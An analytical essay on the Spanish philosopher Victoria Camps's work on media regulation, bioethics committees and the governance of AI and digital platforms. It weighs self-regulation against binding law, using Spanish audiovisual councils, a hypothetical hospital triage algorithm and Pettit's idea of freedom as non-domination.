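# Victoria Camps on regulating digital technology and AI

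## Who is Victoria Camps, and what had she regulated before AI?

Victoria Camps, born in Barcelona in 1941, is a Spanish moral philosopher who has also spent much of her life on public bodies that make rules or advise on them. She took her doctorate at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona in 1975, became a full professor of ethics in 1986 and was the university's vice-rector from 1990 to 1993. These dates come from the career summary in *Bioethics must, above all, be interdisciplinary* (2024), an interview that the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC) published before a conference on digital health. Interviewers now ask her about algorithms, personal data and artificial intelligence. Her answers tend to be brief, and they are easier to follow with some knowledge of her earlier work, when legislators were worried about television.

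Her first public post was in the Senate, the upper house of the Spanish parliament, where she sat with the Catalan socialists from 1993 to 1996. By 2006 she was a member of the Catalan Audiovisual Council, which supervises radio and television in Catalonia. In medicine, she has headed the Víctor Grífols i Lucas Foundation, a Barcelona body that promotes the study of bioethics (UOC gives the year as 1998), and the bioethics committees of Catalonia and of Spain. On these committees, people from several disciplines discuss ethical questions in medicine and biology and advise the authorities. She was also a permanent member of the Council of State, the Spanish government's highest advisory body, which gives opinions on draft laws and regulations. A decree in the official gazette, BOE's *Real Decreto 891/2022, de 18 de octubre* (2022), records her resignation from the council and from the presidency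 of its Seventh Section.

Camps writes a good deal about *autorregulación*, a Spanish word that can mean either personal or industry self-regulation. Personal self-regulation refers to the limits that people set on their own conduct, as when a presenter decides not to make a cruel joke. In *Ofensas y libertad de expresión*, an article for the Catalan council's journal, Camps defends a measure of self-censorship on this ground, as part of the self-control that anyone needs in order to live with others. Industry self-regulation refers to rules that companies or a profession write and enforce for themselves, without a public authority. A channel that breaks an industry code answers at most to the other signatories. Binding law differs from both because a public authority can enforce it with orders or penalties, so a channel that breaks a statute may have to pay a fine or give up its licence.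 When Camps discusses television, *autorregulación* usually means self-regulation by broadcasters and the people who work for them.

### The Senate commission on television

A 1988 law opened Spanish television to private channels, and competition for viewers soon led to complaints. Tresserras (2005), in *Les autoritats independents de l'audiovisual*, traces the public outcry to coverage of the murder of the girls of Alcàsser, a notorious crime of the early 1990s, and to late-night programmes that in effect staged parallel trials. The channels had already signed a self-regulation agreement with the education ministry and the regional education departments on 26 March 1993. Sánchez-Apellániz (1999), a former viewers' ombudsman at a regional channel, writes in *¿Regular o educar?* that the channels mostly failed to honour it.

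The Senate responded by setting up a special commission on television content, chaired by Camps. As she recalled in *La educación en medios, más allá de la escuela* (2009), the European Television without Frontiers directive had just passed into Spanish law, and for the first time there seemed to be a legal basis for some control over what the channels broadcast, above all to protect children. About a hundred experts gave evidence. The senators were surprised to learn that other countries had standing "audiovisual councils" that supervise how broadcasting law is applied and defend viewers against an industry whose main interest is advertising revenue.

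According to Sánchez-Apellániz, the commission concluded that self-regulation should play a decisive role in protecting fundamental rights, through duties that the media profession would impose on itself. The commission asked for viewers' associations strong enough to monitor compliance and offset the lobbies, and for an independent authority that would take up proposals from society and give the channels common criteria for rating their programmes. It also recommended reorganising audiovisual law and giving RTVE, the state broadcaster, a new statute.

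The commission called the authority the Higher Council for Audiovisual Media and intended it to support viewers' rights where the companies' self-regulation did not work. The council would monitor compliance with the law and the professional codes, mediate in disputes, and ask advertisers and broadcasters to withdraw or correct unlawful advertising. The state would have to obtain a report from the council before renewing or revoking a licence. The council would also collect viewers' complaints and report each year to the lower house on the condition of the sector. The functions that Sánchez-Apellániz lists are mostly soft powers and do not include fining anyone or awarding licences.

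The proposal passed on 15 November 1995 by 235 votes to 3, though Camps's article puts the approval in 1996. Camps writes that every party changed its mind when the time came to turn it into a law, because the private broadcasters pressed hard against the council and no government had the will or the courage to propose it. Camps had a stake in the outcome, and the parties did keep returning to the idea, putting forward more than ten proposals for such a body between 1997 and 2003 without agreeing on one. Still, a near-unanimous vote that produced no law suggests that the obstacle lay outside the Senate.

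### The argument at Girona

Camps explained the thinking behind the proposal at a round table in Girona on 7 June 1997, after she had left the Senate. The round table was part of the annual conference of the Societat Catalana de Comunicació, the Catalan society for communication research, which devoted that morning to regulation and self-regulation in the media. The society later published a short summary of each speaker's remarks in *VII Conferència Anual de la SCC*.

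Camps accepted that television, the leading mass medium, needs an audience and that its basic function is to entertain, though she did not think this justified everything. She argued that competition pushes channels towards uniformity rather than variety. Neither legislation nor self-regulation through professional codes had worked satisfactorily, and viewers could not correct the channels because Spain lacked associations to express their preferences. The commission's main recommendation was therefore to create a council.

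This verdict on codes is harsher than one would expect from the chair of a commission that had just given self-regulation a decisive role. The two positions are consistent if self-regulation is the right instrument but fails when nobody outside the industry monitors it, and the fate of the 1993 agreement is decent evidence for that reading.

The summary does not explain why legislation should also fail, which is less obvious, but Camps gave reasons a decade later. The directive required states to prevent broadcasts that might harm children physically, mentally or morally. She argued in 2009 that to apply such a rule, a regulator has to link a programme to a child's behaviour, and that nobody can verify the link because no single influence explains how people behave. She doubted that the wording gave a regulator enough grounds to ban anything except outright pornography. Nor did she think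 more precise criteria would help, because broadcasters would reject them as an invasion of free expression. *¿Todo vale?* (Camps Cervera, 2008) argues that, in practice, the law leaves so much discretion over the limits of expression that almost anything is accepted unless it leads to a court case. She therefore asked the media to accept two minimum duties, not to harm people and not to harm democracy, and to take seriously their obligation to regulate themselves. The article's byline calls her president of the Catalan council, but other sources list her as a member.

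This argument concerns the limits of laws that forbid content according to its effects. It does not apply to rules on advertising time or programme labelling, which a regulator can check with a clock and a recording. Camps never suggested doing without those rules, and she said in 2009 that she was not giving up on regulation.

Two of the other speakers at Girona ran bodies that represented the alternatives of self-regulation and public regulation. Llorenç Gomis presided over the Consell de la Informació, an industry self-regulation body that had grown out of the congress of Catalan journalists the previous December. By the time Sánchez-Apellániz wrote, 43 institutions and media companies had joined, thereby accepting its moral authority to judge breaches of the journalists' code. Lluís de Carreras presided over the first Catalan Audiovisual Council, a public body created by statute. Gomis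 thought the two could complement each other. De Carreras's difficulty was that most of the programmes people watched in Catalonia came from outside it, beyond his council's reach.

### The Catalan council and its powers

The council that de Carreras led was a by-product of Camps's commission. In 1996 the Catalan parliament was working on a cable television law and, Tresserras recalls, included some of the commission's conclusions in it. The resulting council was weak. Fernández Alonso, in *Tres grandes ejes de la política de radio y televisión en Cataluña*, describes a body of thirteen members, five of them appointed by the government, that gave advice and monitored content but could not issue rules or punish anyone.

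In May 2000, BOE's *Ley 2/2000, de 4 de mayo, del Consejo del Audiovisual de Cataluña* (2000) made the council an independent authority that regulated broadcast content. It could issue binding instructions to broadcasters, and open and decide penalty proceedings. The law also requires the council to keep its measures in proportion to the conduct and to promote self-regulation in the industry.

The Catalan parliament then strengthened the council twice. A 2004 law, which all five parliamentary groups supported, let the council suspend a service provisionally for up to six months and made its reports on licence applications binding on the government. A broader audiovisual law of December 2005 let it order a broadcaster off the air permanently after repeated serious offences within a year.

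Tresserras, a member of the council, said in 2005 that twenty to twenty-five analysts checked recordings of the main stations and that the public sent in 800 to 1,000 complaints a year. The council never intervened before a broadcast. Tresserras was willing to call this part of the job a "content police", though he disliked the sound of it.

Camps used the same comparison to play down the function, writing that police work of that sort is possible only in very exceptional cases. In her account, audiovisual councils mainly contribute to co-regulation, by which she meant getting television companies and citizens' organisations to improve programming together. The councils can propose interpretations of vague legal norms and persuade professionals that they share the responsibility. They can also support media education in schools, on which the Catalan council published a white paper in 2002.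 She wanted the people who schedule programmes for children's viewing hours to ask themselves whether they would like their own children to watch those programmes.

On 21 December 2005 the council announced that COPE, a radio network belonging to the Catholic Church, had breached the constitutional requirement of truthfulness in two of its programmes. In El Temps (2005), an interviewee speaking for the council said this was its first finding of a breach and that any later proceedings would carry sanctions. The new audiovisual law passed days later, and both became part of the same dispute about censorship.

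Camps defended the council in the magazine *Telos*. She told Beceiro (2006), in *Anhelado y polémico Consejo Audiovisual de España*, that the controversy came mainly from ignorance. She said that such councils had existed for many years, the Catalan one for six, and that the media had treated the Catalan council's recent decisions unfairly. She also saw groups behind the dispute that had an interest in preventing a council for the whole of Spain.

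The opposition was based on constitutional objections as well as ignorance. The criminal lawyer Enrique Gimbernat, whom Fernández Alonso cites, argued that letting an administrative body close a station, even temporarily, violated article 20.5 of the Spanish constitution, which allows the seizure of publications and recordings only by court order. The conservative Partido Popular challenged the 2005 law in the Constitutional Court, and the judgment in BOE (2017) sets out a related complaint, that the council could take away the right to broadcast without sufficient grounds or safeguards. The party's position was not entirely consistent, since it had voted for the power of temporary suspension in 2004, but that does not weaken Gimbernat's argument.

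Camps comes closest to an answer in her article on offence. She argues that the media take part in public life and so cannot judge their own conduct impartially. Someone outside has to judge it, but leaving all such judgement to the courts would hamper democratic participation. An audiovisual council can instead act as the "impartial spectator", the detached observer that moral philosophers have long appealed to. This is a good argument for having a body that examines broadcasts and publishes its opinion of them. It is a weaker argument for giving that body a power of closure, because an observer can judge a broadcast without being able to stop it.

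### A council for the whole of Spain

The government tried again in December 2005, when it published a draft bill for a state audiovisual council of seven members, whom the lower house would choose by a two-thirds majority for six-year terms. The council could impose penalties, including temporary suspension, but the government would keep the power to award licences. Camps thought this incoherent, because licensing and assessing content "have to go together", but she was ready to accept it as a beginning. She told Beceiro that broadcasters usually receive such councils badly, so it might be better for the council to start with few powers and acquire others as it proved their usefulness. The Catalan body had grown this way.

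The private broadcasters' association, UTECA, would accept intervention over content only to protect minors, public health and consumers. It thought honour, privacy and political pluralism should be left to existing guarantees in the constitution and ordinary legislation. The region of Madrid moved in the opposite direction from Catalonia and abolished its own audiovisual council in June 2006 in the name of free expression. Milian i Massana and Pons Cánovas, in *Los consejos audiovisuales de las comunidades autónomas*, observe that the council's functions passed to a department of the regional government, which did little to make regulation more independent.

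By 2009 Catalonia, Navarre and Andalusia had councils but the state did not, which Camps called the Spanish anomaly. Each regional council could supervise its regional stations but not the national channels, which reached every home in the same territory. Parliament legislated for a state council in March 2010, but more than a year later nobody had set it up. In 2013 another law gave the job of supervising national television to the general markets and competition regulator, the CNMC, and Spain never got the separate council that the Senate had voted for in 1995.

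## What can AI governance learn from bioethics committees?

The committees Camps served on after leaving broadcasting regulation had less power than the Catalan council, since they could make recommendations but could not punish anyone. People who propose an ethics committee for AI often have this sort of body in mind, though in medicine the name covers committees with very different powers.

### Three kinds of committee

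A hospital ethics committee advises on individual cases, such as whether to go on treating a patient who can no longer express a wish. Staff or relatives bring a case to the committee, and its members discuss it and give an opinion. The doctor and the patient or family still decide. Fernández Portilla and Padrós Bou (2016), in *A propòsit de la deliberació al si dels Comitès d'Ètica Assistencial*, write that setting up such a group implies that nobody has a fully convincing solution. Some hospitals use individual ethics consultants instead, but this removes the discussion between disciplines. The Madrid region was preparing both an advisory committee and a consultancy in September 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *Madrid avanza en la creación del Comité de Bioética* (2026).

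A research ethics committee reviews studies before they begin and can stop them. Spanish law forbids any clinical trial without a committee's favourable opinion. Members check the method as well as the ethics, because a badly designed study exposes people to risk for nothing. AI projects now come before these committees. ISCIII's *XI Jornadas de Aspectos Éticos de la investigación biomédica* (2026), the programme for a training day at Spain's public health research institute, includes three practice cases, two of them on AI.

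A national bioethics committee advises the authorities on policy. Spain's is the Comité de Bioética de España, created by Title VII of BOE's *Ley 14/2007, de 3 de julio, de Investigación biomédica* (2007). Its internal rules (Comité de Bioética de España, 2023) limit it to twelve members from science, law and bioethics. The regions propose half and the central government the other half. The health minister appoints them for four years, renewable once, and can remove them early only on listed grounds, such as a serious breach of their duties. Members may not hold a seat in a government or a parliament.

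The committee's reports are not binding, and their influence depends partly on timing. Its president told Periódico Avenida that more than 90 per cent of Spanish laws begin as government bills, which go through hearings and prior reports that let advisory bodies give their views. Bills from parliamentary groups skip that stage. Under Camps, who presided from 2008 to 2012, the committee commented on early government drafts without being asked. *Un grupo diverso para una decisión casi unánime* (E. de B., 2009) describes an opinion of October 2009 as the committee's first of real weight. A later interviewee, also in Periódico Avenida, thought that commenting uninvited on a euthanasia bill already before parliament would intrude on democratic debate. The committee did so anyway in October 2020, unanimously, and called for palliative care for everyone who needs it. Parliament legalised euthanasia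 five months later.

### Camps on deliberation

Bioethicists usually reason from four principles: avoid harm, do good, respect the patient's autonomy and act justly. Camps argued in *Los filósofos y la bioética* (2007) that these solve no problem by themselves, because people must still decide which principle has priority in a given case, or whether what they think does good really does. In her October 2024 UOC interview on digital health, she gave the example of a patient's autonomy clashing with the desire to help. Since principles conflict and need interpreting, she wants people from different disciplines to reach decisions by deliberating together.

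In the 2007 article, Camps compares an ethics commission to a parliament, because both bring opposed positions closer and end in agreement. She sees a danger that ethics will be reduced to law or to a majority vote, and responds that the exchange of arguments matters more than the final vote. She also cites the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who observed a US commission on biomedical research and found that its members agreed on particular cases more easily than on ideological questions. This is a practical reason for an AI committee to start with cases, since members who can't agree on a definition of fairness may still agree that a hospital should not rank patients by postcode.

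When Rodríguez-Arias and Montero interviewed her in Salamanca on 6 March 2002, Camps listed ethics commissions, codes and citizens' organisations as ways for people to take collective responsibility for matters that concern everyone. She wanted the philosopher to stimulate debate, help to frame problems and connect the disciplines, rather than act as a moralist or a professional "ethicist" who pronounces for or against a solution. She added that the law cannot cover everything. It can set a procedure for informed consent, but someone still has to judge how much to tell a patient who does not want to know.

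By 2024 Camps was describing ethics as asking questions and comparing points of view more than finding definitive answers. The questions alert people to check whether they are using a technology properly, and she wanted this checking to be continuous. This suits software because a supplier can change it long after a hospital has installed it. But an alert achieves little unless somebody has a duty to respond, and in the interview Camps does not say who should have that duty.

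Camps does not appear to have proposed ethics committees for AI outside health care, so any extension of her account to AI in general is other people's work. When Delgado (2025), in *La inteligencia artificial nos ayuda, pero también limita nuestra libertad*, asked her how AI should be regulated, she called on governments and supranational bodies to regulate it and on people to limit their own use, and did not mention committees. The Grífols foundation devoted its 2022 lectures to AI in health. The trustee Pere Ibern wrote the introduction to the published version, Fundació Víctor Grífols i Lucas' *Inteligencia artificial en salud. Retos éticos y científicos* (2023), so it is not evidence of Camps's views.

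### An algorithm that ranks patients

Suppose a hospital wants an algorithm to rank the patients in its emergency department by urgency. The software would read each patient's symptoms, vital signs and medical history, estimate each patient's risk of deteriorating, and show the nurses a list ordered from highest risk to lowest.

The hospital ethics committee could start by asking whether such a tool helps the professional or the patient more, a question that, Camps told UOC, people rarely ask. A list that saves the nurses effort but leaves the sickest people waiting just as long has done little for patients. Members could then ask what the model learned from. If it learned from past admissions, and doctors used to send home too many people who spoke poor Spanish, the software would rank similar patients too low. The principles clash here because a ranking may save lives overall and still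 treat one group unjustly. The committee could advise the hospital to let nurses overrule the list and to tell patients that software helps set the order, though management could ignore this advice.

A research ethics committee could stop the project if the hospital set it up as a study, because the study could not start without the committee's approval. The committee might insist that the software first run silently, so that researchers could compare its rankings with the nurses' decisions before it affected anyone. It might also want the researchers to decide in advance which results would make them stop. But if the hospital bought a finished product and switched it on, there might be no study to approve. The committee with the most power could then review an experimental version used on a few hundred people and never see the version that ranks everyone.

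The national committee would not normally deal with a single hospital's purchase. It could publish a report on ranking by algorithm and recommend, for instance, that a member of staff always make the final decision. The health ministry would then decide whether to make the recommendation a rule.

None of the three could force the developer to hand over its training data, withdraw the product from the market or compensate a patient who was harmed while waiting. Those steps need binding law. The EU's AI Act, which is binding, classes systems for emergency patient triage as high-risk. The Act, which takes effect in stages, requires their providers to control risks, meet data standards and make human oversight possible, and it lets authorities fine those who do not comply. Committees remain useful alongside such rules because people who know the ward are better placed to judge whether the required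 oversight will work in practice, for example whether a nurse with forty patients waiting will ever overrule the list.

### The Spanish committee on digital rights

Spain's bioethics committee had to judge digital policy when the government's digitalisation and AI department sent it the draft Charter of Digital Rights, a political declaration intended to guide later laws. The committee approved its report on 27 January 2021 (Comité de Bioética de España, 2021). Camps was no longer a member, so the report is evidence of what such a committee can do, not of her opinions.

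Because its legal remit is biomedicine and health, the committee concentrated on the articles about health care, research data and neurotechnology, and on one about children. But it opened by criticising the whole draft. Its members thought the charter treated the digital environment as neutral, as though any harm depended on how people used it. They distinguished services designed to help users and take only the data they knowingly give from those designed to attract people with free services, collect as much data as possible, and use it to predict and steer their behaviour. They believed the second design had prevailed.

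They concluded from this that individual consent is a weak protection. The draft said that nobody could manipulate a person's identity against that person's will, and the committee asked whether consent could make manipulation acceptable. People often do not understand what they are agreeing to, or cannot refuse without losing services they need to take part in society. The committee also objected that the draft placed duties on public authorities, parents and teachers but none on the companies that design the platforms. It argued that parents could hardly ensure balanced use while any child could open an account with a false age that nobody checked.

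On medical AI, the draft protected doctors' freedom to reach their own diagnosis. The committee also wanted a guarantee for patients that digital tools would complement human care and never replace it, and it asked for a reference to meaningful human control of AI. It was less protective of individual choice in research. For studies of great value to public health, it would let scientists reuse health records without new consent, provided that codes replaced patients' names. Its main reason was solidarity, since one patient's data may save another's life.

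The objection about the companies is the best part of the report. It comes naturally to people trained in bioethics, who are used to asking whether the weaker party in a relationship is free to refuse. But deliberation between disciplines does not correct an error when nobody present knows the subject well enough to notice it, and the report contains a mistake that better technical or economic knowledge would have prevented. To show how large online pornography is, the members wrote that the industry takes in more than Microsoft, Google, Amazon, eBay, Yahoo, Apple and Netflix combined. Amazon alone had sales of about $386 billion in 2020, far above any credible figure for pornography.

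The committee also advised the government to hold a public debate on the design of the digital environment, ideally at European level, before approving any charter. The government adopted the charter that July, as a text without legal force.

Spain's advisory bodies have since gained more technical expertise. Comité de Bioética de España's *Memoria anual de actividades 2025* (2026) lists Atia Cortés, a computer engineer with a doctorate in AI, among the committee's members. The committee approved one report in 2025, on ethical oversight of health data, and was preparing another with its Portuguese counterpart on excessive screen use among young people. A separate national committee advises on the ethics of all scientific and technical research, under BOE's *Real Decreto 53/2023, de 31 de enero* (2023). Its twelve members' fields include AI, according to ISCIII's *La reunión de Consejos de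 Ética de la UE actualiza el debate* (2023). Its remit can include AI research outside health, but it too is advisory, and its remit does not extend to products already on sale.

### Objections to the analogy

Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher of technology at Oxford, questioned the comparison with medicine in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). He observed that statements of AI ethics had converged on principles much like the four principles of bioethics, and argued that these work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks. Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first. Developers work for companies that answer to shareholders, and the people whom a system affects may not want what the company wants. Medicine's long professional history has also produced detailed norms of good conduct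 and tested ways of applying them. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose the licence to practise or face a malpractice claim, while developers have no comparable system of accountability.

Camps would probably accept much of Mittelstadt's argument. She had written twelve years earlier that principles do not solve problems by themselves, and she told Delgado the same about ethical codes. The argument also applies less to the hospital example than to most uses of AI, because the staff who would use the ranking are bound by medical duties even if its developers are not.

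For AI outside hospitals, the best reply is that medicine's most powerful committees do not depend on shared aims. Drug companies also answer to shareholders, but they submit their trials to research ethics committees because the law requires their approval. The United States made committee review compulsory for federally funded research on people in 1974, after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Medicine already had professional norms, but they did not stop the study. Legislators could give an AI committee a similar veto, and Mittelstadt himself suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems.

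This reply supports committees with legal powers but gives little support to purely advisory ones, whose members have to hope that the people they advise share their aims. Committees also could not review every change to a company's recommendation software. A clinical trial has a protocol and a starting date, whereas the software may change every week. The law would have to specify which changes need approval.

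Another complaint is that companies set up ethics committees to avoid regulation. In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), Ben Wagner warned that firms could use ethics as a soft substitute for law. Rafael Ribó, then the Catalan ombudsman, recalls in the conference proceedings *Intel·ligència artificial i drets humans* (Síndic de Greuges de Catalunya, 2020) that one of the big American technology companies told him it was creating an ethics committee. He answered that it should create a human rights committee instead, because there are many approaches to ethics. Such bodies can also be short-lived. In 2019 Google announced an external council on AI ethics and dissolved it little more than a week later, after employees protested about its membership.

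Company committees see products before any regulator does and can raise problems that no law yet covers. A committee can also have some independence inside the institution it reviews. Many research ethics committees belong to hospitals that want the research to go ahead, but the law regulates their membership and forbids the hospital to proceed without them. A company could imitate part of this by appointing outsiders for fixed terms and letting them publish their advice, though it could still abolish the arrangement at any time. Ribó's suggestion would give the committee a firmer standard to apply, but the company would still choose its members.

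## Does Camps prefer self-regulation or law?

Camps has sometimes sounded content with self-regulation in the digital world. In June 2021 she preferred it to a code of rules, but in November 2025 she said that governments have to regulate AI. The two remarks conflict less than they seem to, because *autorregulación* in her digital statements mostly means personal self-regulation, rather than a company regulating itself through, for example, an ethics committee it can abolish. She can therefore want users to restrain themselves and also want binding laws on companies.

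Camps had shown her confidence in personal responsibility during the first COVID-19 lockdown, in an interview that Fundación Pablo VI published as *El COVID nos ha hecho ver de forma cruda y brutal nuestros errores*. She contrasted Spain's coercive lockdown with Sweden's reliance on civic commitment, and said that trust makes people responsible and very restrictive rules do not. But she also thought that if the state held people's data to protect their health, it would have to be very strictly controlled so that it didn't use the data to discriminate. That concern is relevant to platforms too, since they hold a great deal of personal data.

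### Consumer freedom and domination

Camps sat on the steering council of a seminar on the "digital footprint" that Fundación Pablo VI, a Catholic foundation in Madrid, ran from November 2019 to June 2021. She opened the seventh session, on 12 November 2020, with a paper on the freedom and responsibility of consumers. Richard Benjamins, who worked on data and AI strategy at the telecoms company Telefónica, replied, and a long debate followed. The foundation's published summary, *Libertad y responsabilidad del consumidor en la era digital* (2020), combines the paper, the reply and the debate, and attributes only the passage on the philosopher Philip Pettit to Camps by name.

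The summary starts with Benjamin Constant's 1819 distinction between ancient freedom, which meant taking part in public life, and modern freedom, which means independence, the ability to do whatever the law does not forbid, without any commitment to the common good. On this account, modern freedom was progress for individuals, but a society also needs the civic commitment that the ancients valued. Camps probably introduced the distinction, since it leads into the discussion of Pettit and she described freedom in similar terms five years later.

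Pettit defends freedom as non-domination. To dominate someone is to be able to interfere arbitrarily in that person's choices, whether or not one does so. Pettit's well-known illustration is a slave with a kind master, who may never give an unwelcome order but could give one at any time. Camps noted that legislation interferes with all citizens, but that other kinds of interference can control people without their always noticing. The summary's examples are the domination of women over the centuries and of minorities. In Pettit's theory, law interferes with people but does not dominate them as long as they can control and contest it.

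The participants then turned to digital life. People now have more information than ever and can join political debate from home, so they may believe they are unusually free while propaganda they cannot detect influences them. Platforms earn money by holding users' attention and selling it to advertisers. Someone countered that advertising pays for email, maps and search, which much of the world's population could not afford if companies charged for them. That sounds like the business perspective Benjamins was there to provide, but the summary does not identify the speaker.

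The participants looked mainly to the individual for a remedy. They described moral autonomy as living by rules one sets for oneself. They thought that consumers who give up rights to the platforms out of a passion for consuming are immature in Kant's sense, and that people become mature through education at home and at school, and through the example of politicians and institutions. The summary describes each person's responsibility to stay free as the effective answer at a time when neither companies nor laws offer a fully reliable one, though it also suggests "hybrid solutions". This emphasis on the individual fits Constant's view better than Pettit's.

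### A feed that the platform can change at will

Suppose a woman uses a social network to follow local news and her neighbourhood association. The company that runs it decides the order of the posts in her feed and can change that order overnight, for everyone or for her alone, without telling her. Suppose also that the company never abuses this power, and that for ten years the feed shows her what she would have chosen herself.

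She is free by Constant's standard of modern liberty, since nobody stops her from doing anything lawful. On Pettit's view, the company still dominates her, because she sees the association's posts only as long as the company is willing to show them.

Limiting her own use does little about this. She can sensibly keep to twenty minutes a day and check the news elsewhere, but the company still decides what she sees in those twenty minutes. She could also leave. Camps told Delgado that she does not use social networks herself, and that she knows professionals who have never owned a mobile phone because they do not want to depend on one. This works for people whose colleagues and neighbours will take the trouble to reach them another way. The woman in the example would escape the company's power over her reading, but she would lose touch with the association.

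Industry self-regulation would not free her either. The company could publish a code promising never to bury local posts, but it could withdraw the code just as easily. A law could require the company to announce changes, offer a feed in date order and let outside auditors inspect the ranking, with fines if it refused. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict someone's tastes or behaviour. Camps does not seem to have drawn this conclusion from Pettit in public, but his definition strongly supports it.

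The company's power over the woman differs partly in degree from a newspaper editor's power over readers. Editors also rearrange their front pages at will, but few people would say that they dominate their readers. An editor prints the same front page for everyone, so readers and rivals can compare it with others, and a reader can change newspapers without losing friends. If the woman could take her contacts to another network, the company would have much less power over her. Rules that make switching easy might therefore do as much for her freedom as rules about the feed.

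A regulator with power over feeds could also dominate people, a danger that critics of the Catalan broadcasting council feared. Pettit's theory requires that citizens be able to contest the regulator's decisions, in court if necessary. The risk of domination is a reason to limit the regulator's powers, but not a reason to leave the company's power unlimited.

Camps has given a different reason not to rely on law alone. She took part in a public debate with the lawyer Paloma Llaneza and the film director Nacho Vigalondo about whether law can keep pace with technology. In *Regulation and innovation*, an undated post on Telefónica's website, Flores paraphrases Camps as saying that laws are not enough without civic culture and institutional responsibility. The debate was in Fundación Telefónica's *Digital Rights Series*, part of a programme that runs from 2024 to 2026.

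She is right that law needs this support. A right to a feed in date order achieves little if nobody cares enough to use it, or if the authorities are unwilling to fine a popular company. People who accept the reasons for a rule may also do more than it requires, as the participants in the 2020 session observed. But law can bind even a company whose managers think it foolish, provided that officials and judges apply it. Personal self-regulation protects only the users who manage to resist software designed to hold their attention.

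In the same debate, according to Flores, Camps said that people believe they decide how to use technology, but the design of institutions or companies often sets the framework. Llaneza's example was default settings, which produce most of the data that people generate without their making any conscious decision. People cannot easily exercise restraint over a setting they have never seen, so this part of Camps's argument favours law.

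### Do rules go out of date too quickly?

Camps favoured self-regulation over a code of rules that very quickly becomes obsolete, according to Fundación Pablo VI's *Se clausura el Seminario Permanente "La Huella Digital"*. The foundation is paraphrasing what she said on 24 June 2021, when the seminar closed with a debate between four members of its steering council. Asked there whether technology is neutral, she answered that nothing human beings have made is neutral. The foundation quotes her directly as saying that freedom and limits go closely together and that "we" must set the limits for ourselves. She admitted that this is getting harder in the world of technology.

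The Spanish phrase for what she rejected, *código normativo*, could mean a statute or a professional code, and it is unclear from the context which she meant. Her other remarks that day also weaken the case for relying on self-restraint. If technology is not neutral, its design influences people before they decide anything, and if they find it ever harder to limit themselves, someone else will have to set more of the limits.

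The worry about obsolescence is reasonable. Ortega-Esquembre (2023), in *Sobre los diferentes ritmos del derecho y la Inteligencia Artificial*, borrows from the sociologist Hartmut Rosa the idea that politics has fallen behind technology. Before a parliament can legislate, the public has to recognise a problem, and legislators have to learn enough about it and then agree. Nobody can speed this up indefinitely, because people can only exchange arguments so fast. He dates the European Commission's first systematic work on AI regulation to April 2018. The Commission proposed a law three years later, after a public consultation that drew 1,215 contributions.

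The AI Act then took until August 2024 to come into force. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, which appeared during the negotiations, so legislators had to add such rules. Ortega-Esquembre had warned that the European framework might become obsolete as fast as AI advanced.

But he does not conclude that self-regulation should replace law. When law comes late, he argues, market forces prevail in the meantime, and the interests of the big technology companies become the effective rules. Ethical norms can be adopted faster than statutes, but people still have to notice the problem, understand it and deliberate about it. Following Jürgen Habermas, he adds that morality needs legal institutions to make up for its weaknesses in knowledge, organisation and motivation. He prefers slow regulation to none. Law does not always come late, either,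 as bans on human cloning existed before the technology did.

Ortega-Esquembre means norms that a society works out together. Personal self-regulation can be much quicker, since anyone can decide tonight to leave the phone in another room. But it is quick only against dangers the user can see. The woman in the example cannot make a rule for herself about a ranking change she doesn't know about.

Better drafting can deal with part of the problem. Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela, takes this approach in *¿Qué le pide la inteligencia artificial al derecho?* (Barro Ameneiro, 2025), published in the *Anuario de Filosofía del Derecho*, a Spanish yearbook of legal philosophy. He accepts that AI develops too fast for legislators to keep rewriting laws, so he wants them to regulate the uses of AI, and the criteria those uses must meet, rather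 than the technology itself. He thinks the AI Act does this, at least in spirit. A rule about one particular ranking algorithm might be useless within a year, whereas a rule that lets users refuse personalised ranking would also cover its replacement.

Barro also argues that an ethical framework must not replace law where society considers compliance essential. Like Wagner, he distrusts companies' ethics committees and calls many of them "ethics-washing". He acknowledges that many of his colleagues in AI research do not want clear legal limits, but he thinks uncertainty about the rules hurts innovators more than having rules does.

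General criteria last longer than specific ones but leave more to interpretation, as Camps found with the European television directive's rule on harm to children. A durable rule for platforms would need a standard that an inspector can check. An inspector can easily establish, for example, whether users can switch off personalised ranking, but it may take years of argument to establish whether the ranking has harmed them.

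The organisers presented the seminar's recommendations at the same closing event, and Fundación Pablo VI published them as the work of about thirty experts. Camps is listed as one of the nine members of the steering council, with executives from BBVA, Mapfre and Santander, but none of the recommendations is credited to her personally. The first is to regulate by principles rather than detailed rules, because technology is complex and changes quickly. This resembles her remark about obsolescence, but the experts did not treat it as a reason to do without law. They wanted heavy penalties for serious, documented harm, wherever the responsible party is based, and a legal duty to make every data process traceable to someone who answers for it. They also wanted voluntary codes to complement regulation, with outside reviewers checking that companies followed them.

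The experts did not think regulators could control software development itself. They advised regulators to focus on the data that goes in, the purposes it serves and the legitimacy of the results, which is close to Barro's later advice. They also thought it legitimate to keep debating whether to break up large technology companies or bring parts of digital traffic under collective control.

The chapter on education makes each person responsible for staying free, as in the 2020 session, and says people should learn to free themselves from domination they do not notice, including hidden commercial persuasion. On Pettit's view, the penalties would be too narrow, because they apply only after documented harm and the company in the example has harmed nobody. The duty of traceability fits his view better, since it makes companies answerable for how they use data before any harm occurs.

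### Her statements in 2025

In 2025 Camps published *La sociedad de la desconfianza* ("The Society of Distrust"), which grew out of her reflections after the pandemic. Ara interviewed her about the book on 23 September in *Being free is not doing whatever you want* (2025). She said that being free means asking oneself what one should do, and that the answer should always take other people into account. She also described freedom as building one's own personality instead of receiving it from outside influences. The journalist mentions public distrust of AI, but Camps does not discuss rules for AI in the interview. Neither this interview nor Delgado's attributes a proposal on AI regulation to the book.

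Delgado asked Camps about the book's distinction between negative and positive freedom. She defined negative freedom as doing everything one likes within the law, which is close to Constant's modern freedom. Positive freedom takes account of improving oneself and society. She did not mention Pettit, whose theory would have given her a more direct argument for regulating platforms. A user who thinks hard about everything she reads and how it affects others could have positive freedom in this sense, but the company could still rearrange her feed.

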